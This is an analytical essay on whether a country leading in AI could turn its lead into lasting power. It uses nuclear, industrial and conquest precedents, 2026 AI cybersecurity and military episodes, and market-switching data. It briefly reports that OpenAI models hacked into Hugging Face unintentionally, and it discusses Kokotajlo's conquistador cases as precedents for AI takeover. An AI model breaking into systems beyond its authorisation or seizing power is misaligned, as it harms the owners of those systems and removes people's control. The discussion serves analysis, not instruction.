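Americans consistently overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if it worked in secret. In September 1948, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Yet according to Andrew Brown, the American, British and Canadian leaders had publicly declared in November 1945 that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic power.

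Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it was still weak. The historian Gentile describes the idea of preventive war as widespread, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first violated a powerful American ideal. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the main argument for it, that American superiority would never be greater. But *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from the same year, doubted that even a completely successful atomic attack would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or keep its army out of Western Europe. The United States could therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect. Forecasts of a long atomic monopoly had also made waiting look safer than it was.

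The American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States could make it decisive. An AI leader would avoid part of this problem because it can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns. Faster progress would not help if both countries shared it. If research and production had been ten times as fast in both countries, the monopoly would have lasted five months and ended with the same 170 bombs. The Soviet Union was not far behind on the hydrogen bomb either, testing a full one in 1955, three years after the United States.

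### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead lasted roughly a century, but it built up slowly. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, it took 170 years to slightly more than double. Broadberry attributes Britain's rise mainly to how rarely its economy shrank.

Industrialisation alone seems to have raised Britain's share of world output by less than the eightfold that Davidson's Forethought essay takes as a guide for the United States. The economist Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share at about 1% in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. On those figures, the share took nearly four centuries to rise eightfold, most of that time before the first factories, and only tripled between 1700 and 1870. If American output tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the United States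 would go from a quarter of world output to half, just short of the majority that Davidson's argument requires.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 to 1824, and from 1774 to 1843 it banned exports of textile machinery and, later, of other machines and tools. Neither policy worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, emigrated in 1789 and helped to set up America's first successful water-powered cotton mill. Ten years later, William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium. The bans may have delayed rivals, but workers' knowledge was hard to confine, as AI training recipes are now.

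Other countries had begun to follow Britain's example by the late nineteenth century, and by the beginning of the twentieth the United States had a higher income per head than Britain. Broadberry attributes much of the American and German success in overtaking Britain to workers moving out of agriculture, a shift Britain had made earlier. So followers can grow faster than a leader for reasons that have little to do with the leader's inventions.

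Industry helped Britain pay for the world's strongest navy, expand its empire and defeat China in the Opium Wars. It did not let Britain dictate terms to France, Germany or the United States, which were close enough behind to buy or copy what they needed. Britain also relied on foreign customers, and for much of the nineteenth century its cotton industry sold more than half of its output abroad.

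### The Spanish conquests

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a tiny group can conquer a huge region with technology and strategy that are only somewhat better. He was asking whether an AI could seize power, but the same cases are also relevant to how large a lead a country would need.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and in 1521 he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Steel, horses and guns helped, but the Spaniards had few guns and could still be killed. Kokotajlo thinks they also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned in earlier conquests.

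Most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs were not Spanish. At the final siege, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. To explain the conquest, the historian Matthew Restall emphasises disease and divisions among the indigenous peoples, along with steel weapons, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

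Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo, argued that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also reached Tenochtitlan before the final siege. Kokotajlo answered that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength should have crushed a few hundred invaders, and that Cortés had found his main allies before the epidemic. Barnett thought that a society losing so many people and leaders could no longer organise itself, so its strength would fall by far more than its population.

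Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. He says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the reading left his overall opinion unchanged. The timing in Mexico only partly supports him. Cortés had held the emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan before smallpox struck the city, but by then the Aztecs had also driven him out with heavy losses. Barnett has the stronger case on Peru.

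In the third conquest, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers and sometimes from enemies who had more cannon. Disease played no part in his victories. This example is the most relevant to market share, because Portugal started with almost none of the region's trade and took some by force. But it never controlled the trade completely, and by the 1560s much of the pepper bound for Europe was again travelling by the older Red Sea route.

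Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for about three centuries, a far more lasting result than that of the American monopoly. But the Aztecs and Incas had never seen horses, steel or guns, whereas country B knows roughly what A's systems can do and has similar ones a few months later. Even so, the Incas learned to fight back. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and resistance continued until 1572.

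Cortés needed partners rather than customers. If A resembled him, it would win by persuading countries on B's side to join it. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies, which gives A's potential partners a reason to be wary.

### Ding's diffusion thesis

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first matters less than these comparisons suggest. He thinks a country gains most when a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through the many industries that can use it, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. This differs from the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

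Germany led the world in synthetic dyes in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead. For Britain, Ding stresses the spread of machinery through many trades more than the success of cotton, its major export.

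His thesis is therefore a poor argument for market share, because it concerns use at home, while a country gains foreign market share by selling abroad. Britain earned money from the machinery it sold abroad after 1843, but the machines raised productivity in the buyers' countries. The same would be true of AI that B sold to foreign banks and factories.

A country can also use AI from foreign suppliers. If A's people and firms account for 20% of world AI use, and A's suppliers provide 10%, at least half of the AI used in A comes from abroad. A could still do well by Ding's standard, although B could threaten to cut A off. RAND's proposal for a "diffusion marathon" is also about how widely a country uses AI, which its exports do not measure.

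Ding's thesis challenges the idea that the first country to reach the frontier wins, but his cases involve technologies that people had to learn to use. AI that can do a worker's job may need far fewer newly trained engineers, and could spread faster wherever there are enough data centres and robots.

### Choosing the cases

Kokotajlo argues that he did not cherry-pick his three conquerors, because they all came from the same small region at about the same time. After choosing Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted he would find a similar story elsewhere, and found Afonso. That is better than picking all three with hindsight, but he was looking for another success. A fair test would count every expedition with a similar technological advantage, including failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's. Narváez, whom the Spanish governor had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with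 about 300 men, and only four survived.

The nuclear monopoly has the opposite weakness. It was a single case in which the leader held back, so it cannot show what a more ruthless government would have gained by using its lead. A leader that expected its rival to catch up within months might also be less patient than Truman.

None of these technologies improved itself as automated AI research might. Britain's came closest, because steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal and machine tools made better machine tools, but income per head still took well over a century to double. Cortés's early successes brought him allies who made later successes easier, but these allies enlarged his army without improving his weapons. A proponent can fairly object that the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about a lead that widens by itself. The same objection applies to Britain and Cortés,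 so a proponent who makes it has to rest the case for takeoff on growth models and experiments instead of these precedents.

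## Cases from 2026 of capabilities held by one or two laboratories

Unlike the leads in military and economic history, three episodes from 2026 involved AI. Anthropic built a model that could find software flaws better than almost any person, and withheld that level of ability from the public for nine weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The United States used AI to choose thousands of targets in a war against Iran. These episodes are small tests of durability (how long a capability stayed exclusive) and conversion (what its holder managed to do with it).

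### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that were unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

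Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair the software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

The best early result came from the web browser Firefox. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. By June, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the bottleneck had moved to verifying the flaws, reporting them to maintainers and patching the software.

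At that point Anthropic was still discussing with other organisations how to review and patch many more flaws in open-source software, and was looking for ways to make its reports easier for maintainers to act on. Firefox has paid engineers who can act on a report at once, but volunteers maintain much open-source software, so probably few other projects could match Firefox's result.

Glasswing's slow repairs are good evidence that fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them, but not that a hostile owner of Mythos Preview would have been slow to use it or achieved little. Every flaw that a maintainer has not yet repaired is a possible way in. An attacker needs only a few that work and doesn't have to persuade a maintainer to accept a patch, whereas a defender has to fix nearly all of them.

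The repairs also reduced any advantage the United States might have had from knowing about the flaws. A patch for Linux protects Chinese servers as well as American ones, so once everyone has installed it, American spies can no longer use the flaw.

### How long Anthropic was alone

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives about 50 organisations access |
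| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners |
| 1 September | OpenAI says that its Astra model has reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold |
| 23 October | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests |

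AISI's tests suggest that OpenAI was only weeks behind. In June, Anthropic still wrote as if nobody else had a model of this class, and expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months. But in July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone intending it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI then took an approach similar to Anthropic's, planning to release Astra widely but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

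The Chinese date is less certain. Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro 199 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 attacks networks at least as well as Mythos Preview, China took no more than about six and a half months to match Mythos Preview at that task. But breaking into a simulated network differs from finding new flaws in well-tested code, and in July Moonshot's previous model was far behind at turning known flaws into working attacks. Nobody has published a date on which a Chinese laboratory matched everything Mythos Preview could do.

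Anthropic made the ability more widely available before any Chinese company did. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners. This release came nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A country that wanted to keep such a capability to itself would have to stop its companies from selling it, and would need safeguards that customers could not get round.

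The companies planned for a short lead. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They have a commercial interest in selling defences, but the dates in the table suggest the warning was roughly right.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

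Mythos Preview was also good at attacking cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both.

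On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

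Because the dates are secret, outsiders can't calculate how long either company was the only one with this capability. It is also unclear from the joint statement whether the two found the same weaknesses. But if two laboratories make discoveries of this kind within months of each other, a third could probably do so too. Locking up a model's weights doesn't stop others from studying the same mathematics. The announcement may even help them, since every other laboratory can learn from it that AI can find such weaknesses. Davidson made the same point about OpenAI's announcement of o1.

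An American lead does not end when two American companies independently make the same discovery. Both companies reported to the same government, and nothing public shows whether a Chinese laboratory has found anything similar. If one has, it might well have told only its own government. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

### What the home government gets

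The American government learned of the weaknesses before the public did and helped decide what the companies would disclose and when. Britain got its information from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirming that the discovery was new and valid. He referred questions about who had made it and why the details were secret to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

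This kind of capability can give a country power without factories or foreign customers. If country A's laboratories find a weakness in cryptography that country B uses, A's spies may be able to read B's messages until B replaces that cryptography. Depending on the kind of weakness, they might also be able to read messages they recorded earlier. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that it could be useful to states. There is no public evidence that the United States has used it.

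But A's own banks and ministries probably rely on the same algorithms. On 2 December, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It could hardly warn so many Americans without also warning Beijing, and the new standards are public. To protect itself, the United States therefore gave up part of whatever advantage it had.

Switching to post-quantum encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, although post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. Whitehouse added that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. A large installed base can therefore help a country use a discovery quickly,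 because suppliers such as Apple and Microsoft can send a repair to customers around the world. Those customers use ordinary software rather than AI, but a supplier of AI services could do the same.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying in July that AI was getting good at breaking codes just as the internet was changing to new ones. If no replacement had been ready, a laboratory that found a way to break the old codes could have kept its advantage for much longer.

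Checking results can also slow their use. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because it makes an attack somewhat faster without making it practical. A computer can verify a formal proof of the improvement, but a human expert often has to check that it proves the right statement.

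The state where a laboratory is based can also strongly influence who uses its models, even if it doesn't own the company. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the American government had used its export control powers to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, professional security teams could apply to use a later version, Mythos 5.1. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, says that frontier companies promised in a "White House Accord" to act in the interest of Americans and the world.

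### AI targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven can identify targets, rank them, suggest which unit should attack and draw up a new list after each strike. Anthropic's Claude had been part of the system since late 2024.

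American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI also cut the time needed to get intelligence to a pilot from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said it achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

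The political result was much weaker, as the strikes did not make Iran give in. By July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

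No laboratory had a monopoly on this capability. Israel had used AI to recommend targets for years. When Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the US government barred it from military work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal could have left the United States without the capability. A government can benefit more from having several good laboratories than from having one that is far ahead.

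Maven's history also qualifies Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new capability within weeks. That may be true when a military only has to put a better model into a system it already uses, but the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, nine years before the war, and Claude had been in the system for more than a year. Such preparation would help a country that reached transformative AI first, and it would also help a rival that had prepared.

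### The dispute over the Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so the public account comes from officials and unnamed sources.

Most reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school had once been part of a military base, and American maps did not show that it had since become a separate civilian building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note never reached those choosing targets because the military's computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab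 school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

The dispute is about whether AI made the mistake more likely. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account. According to the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators considered overreliance on Maven one of the causes, along with bad intelligence and old images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

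Both accounts could be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old mistake, and officers who must approve hundreds of targets in a day have little time to question each one. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell how much that mattered at Minab. Even the military's records may not settle such questions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

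Since the errors at Minab, American commanders have tightened their targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The tighter procedures have slowed the use of AI in targeting.

### Whether capability or its use was the bottleneck

The bottleneck for defenders was acting on what AI found, because it found flaws faster than people could repair them. Weak cryptography will remain in some systems for years after the weakness is discovered. In Iran, the bottleneck was turning military damage into a political result, rather than finding or hitting targets.

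It is harder to tell from these cases what would limit an attacker determined to cripple an equal, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried to overpower anyone, and Iran was far weaker than the United States before AI was involved. If A had used Mythos Preview to attack B's data centres in April, it might have done serious damage before B's defenders had comparable tools. A would still have needed hidden access to the right systems and a way to keep B from recovering.

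The events of 2026 may understate what a future leader could do. Superintelligence could remove some of the delays that limited that year's holders. Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to find flaws and write patches. If AI could also test and install the patches, A could repair its own systems within days while B's stayed open to attack. The leads in 2026 were also short and fairly small, so they are weak evidence about a leader whose systems were 64 times as capable as its rival's.

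These cases may also overstate the advantage of being first. Mythos Preview searched decades of code that only people and much weaker tools had checked, and later models will find fewer easy flaws in the same programs. New weapons would take longer to deploy than a hacking method, and a nuclear-armed enemy could threaten retaliation that Iran could not.

The public record is also biased, because companies publicise the flaws they help to fix, while a government that had used AI to read a rival's messages would keep it secret. Such secrecy would make conversion look harder than it is, and if rivals had made discoveries in secret, American leads would look longer than they are.

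## Market data on how fast users leave an established AI supplier

A leader could win market share back later with a better system only if customers were willing to leave their current supplier. The most detailed data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. Its customers are mostly software developers, who can change models by editing one line of code.

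### How fast developers switch models

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the models sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They measured each model's share of revenue starting four weeks after its first sales, by which time early customers had adopted it. A typical frontier model lost half of its starting share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

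Customers need time to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software. When a better model appeared, half of the eventual shift in use happened within about five and a half weeks. The speed also depended on the task. Frontier models lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but their share of translation did not measurably decline. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to some uses depending more on capability. For example, a trivia app can work with a weaker model than a coding agent, which fails when its model fails.

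One can apply their estimates to countries A and B. If two models have the same price and features, customers eventually divide between them in this ratio:

A's use / B's use = e^(2.74 × gap)

The gap is the difference in capability, measured in standard deviations across models. The best models have gained about 1.06 standard deviations a year, so a six-month lead is a gap of 0.53. With that lead, A's model would eventually get about 4.3 times as much use as B's. If A started with 10% of the market and B with 70%, A would match B's share in about seven weeks, provided it had the chips to serve its new customers.

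That is probably close to the fastest an established supplier could lose users, since people choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect those companies to switch more slowly.

Even on OpenRouter, where customers can switch suppliers at any time, developers left individual models much faster than they left suppliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Yet its supplier, Anthropic, earned more than any other supplier in 106 of 116 weeks because it kept releasing new models.

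### How fast companies change suppliers

Companies spent $177 billion on AI in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). At that rate of growth, a supplier that began the year with half the market, kept all its revenue and won no new business would end the year with about 12%. Country B's share could therefore collapse while its existing customers kept paying for its research.

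The published shares changed quickly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Willison (2024) quotes the same 2023 figures from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. a16z's survey of 100 large companies, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share at about 56%. The investment firm a16z owns part of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, so each investor's figures favour the company it has invested in.

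Payment data are less open to this bias. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, can see which AI suppliers its business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. Because 56.8% paid for any AI at all, at least half of those companies were paying both suppliers.

Market data suggest that companies add an AI supplier more often than they replace one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. In a survey of about 500 respondents, described in SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*, the share using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in a year. OpenAI's share fell only from 62% to 56% in the last six months of that year.

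First-time buyers' choice of supplier changed much faster. In *The Great AI Switching*, a private analysis of Ramp's data, jingwho calculates that OpenAI won 82% of companies buying AI for the first time in March 2024, but only 32% in February 2026. Anthropic's share rose from 13% to 65%. Consumers also seem to use several suppliers at once. The 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an average of 2.83 chat assistants each, though they were more interested in technology than most people.

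### When cheaper models win

Customers do not always choose the most capable model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The chairs want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise how widely companies use them. Their examples do not show how many of the users had left a stronger model for a weaker Chinese one.

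Zhang and colleagues' estimates also imply that a follower would have to charge between a third and two thirds less to offset a three-month lead, depending on which of their two estimates of price sensitivity one uses. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a chief executive who calls the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential".

The best models still took 69.5% of spending in Ramp's October data, slightly more than in September. But spending understates how much cheap models are used. Customer service, where a fast, inexpensive model may be enough, also grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October.

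Suppliers of cheap models lose users easily too. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, found that two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model use in late 2024. About a year later, no open model accounted for more than a quarter.

### Models, chips and data centres

Leaving a data centre costs a customer much more than leaving a model. The times below for agent platforms and government contracts are rough judgements.

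| Layer | What the customer has to change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind a standard interface | A line of code, followed by tests | Weeks to months |
| Agent platform | The software that coordinates the agents | Months |
| Software for chips | Programs tuned to one type of chip | Years |
| Data centres | Leases, servers and power supply | 1 to 20 years |
| Government contracts | Purchasing, security approval and training | Often years |

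Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and needs two engineers for six weeks to move to a rival. If each engineer costs $250,000 a year, the move costs about $58,000. A rival that charges 30% less would save the company that much in ten weeks. If the company spent only $50,000 a year, it would need almost four years to recover the cost of moving. The largest customers therefore have the most reason to switch. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers.

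Anthropic's leases give a rough estimate of the cost of leaving a data centre early. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If the payments are even, the rent is about $25 billion a year, and Anthropic would still owe $75 billion if it left after two years. Even if it could sublet everything for half the rent, it would lose about $38 billion. This loss is 150% of a year's rent, compared with 6% of a year's bill for the company that changes models.

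Changing chips also means changing software. Anthropic can move work between four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but says the software for this took "years of significant investment to build". A company without such software would find it harder to leave its chip supplier.

Agent platforms are probably somewhere in between. In one survey, 52 of the 75 companies with OpenAI's agent platform used it as their main one, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Companies that build their agents on one platform have more to rebuild if they leave, but the survey did not measure how long that takes.

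Governments usually change suppliers slowly, although politics can force a sudden switch, as when the American government barred Anthropic from military work. The House chairs warn that removing Chinese models from American companies would take years. That could be true of a company that has customised a model and built products around it, though a developer on OpenRouter can switch in an afternoon.

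Country B could lose most of its 70% share within months if that share consists of access to models, but it could keep much of it for years if the share consists of data centres. B might then collect rent while its customers ran A's models. This difference helps explain why Anthropic wants the government to lock in American infrastructure abroad.

### Why weak lock-in cuts both ways

*The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that being first does not secure a lasting hold on the AI market because AI has few network effects. Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it. Many users treat models as interchangeable and care about cost, speed and reliability as well as intelligence. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides and say suppliers might still find ways to keep their customers.

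Weak network effects make B's present share a poor asset, as the argument says, but they would also let A's new customers leave just as easily once B had an equally good model. A's advantage of 4.3 to 1 would shrink towards 1 to 1 under Zhang and colleagues' formula. A would have to stay ahead to keep its customers, unless their use of its model improved its technology, as in Sytsma's deployment flywheel.

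Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, half of that lead disappears in roughly 12 to 17 months. The estimate is very uncertain, and it comes from years when people still did most of the research.

Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which covers the company's filing for a stock market listing. This leaves Anthropic, a leading supplier, exposed. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone, but it had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. It is now offering discounts on multi-year contracts, which would make it harder for customers to leave.

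Few large customers seem to have left, though they were free to. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much in total as a year earlier, even counting those who left. But Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to models that users disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was winning back business customers by August.

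### Chips that serve customers

Winning customers can also make it harder to stay ahead. benn argues in *Leaderbored* that the company with the best model attracts so many users that it has to move chips from training to serving them. Its rivals, with fewer users to serve, can use their chips to train a better model. benn sees this pattern in the lead passing from OpenAI to Google, then to Anthropic and back to OpenAI, but acknowledges that this is a simplification, since researchers and data matter too and companies cannot freely move every chip between training and serving.

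Anthropic's accounts suggest that a leader can serve its customers without using most of its chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion may include more than computing, because Forlini puts all of Anthropic's computing costs for the second quarter at $5.6 billion.

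The trade-off was sharper at OpenAI in 2025. The company spent an estimated $8.3 billion on computing for research and $8 billion on serving users, including $3.5 billion on users who did not pay, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Zhang and colleagues. With that $3.5 billion, OpenAI could have increased its research computing by about 42%.

Suppose A uses a fifth of its chips to serve 10% of the world market. To serve 20%, it would need two fifths, leaving a quarter fewer chips for research. If researchers and experimental compute matter about equally, as Cotra assumes, software progress would slow by about 13%. Serving half the market would take every chip A has, unless it found a way to run its models on fewer chips.

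Customers' payments also fund research, and Anthropic earned almost seven dollars in the first half of 2026 for every dollar it spent on serving them. Pursuing market share therefore slows frontier research mainly when a company serves people who do not pay, or when it cannot buy more chips soon enough. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered will only become available between 2028 and 2031. If A expects to automate its research within six months, it has good reason to give its chips to researchers and let some customers go. But selling more now could leave A with more chips by the time research is automated if that is five years away.

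## What the leading AI power must obtain from other countries

Country A can move chips from its customers to its researchers, but it has to buy any additional chips from other countries. If those countries can stop A from expanding before it turns its lead into power, the independence premise fails on the supply side. The United States is the closest real equivalent of A. The writer Sebastian Mallaby points out in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that even the United States relies on Dutch machines and East Asian factories.

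### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California but owns no chip factories. The chips' circuits are so small that printing them on a silicon wafer takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do this. The machines contain German mirrors and lasers. ASML makes their light sources in San Diego, which gives the US government some influence over where it ships the machines.

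The factory also needs very pure wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print the circuit pattern. Japanese companies lead in both, and another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all the insulating film that goes under powerful processors.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, then turns the wafers into processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. Two of the three large HBM producers are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, mostly in Taiwan.

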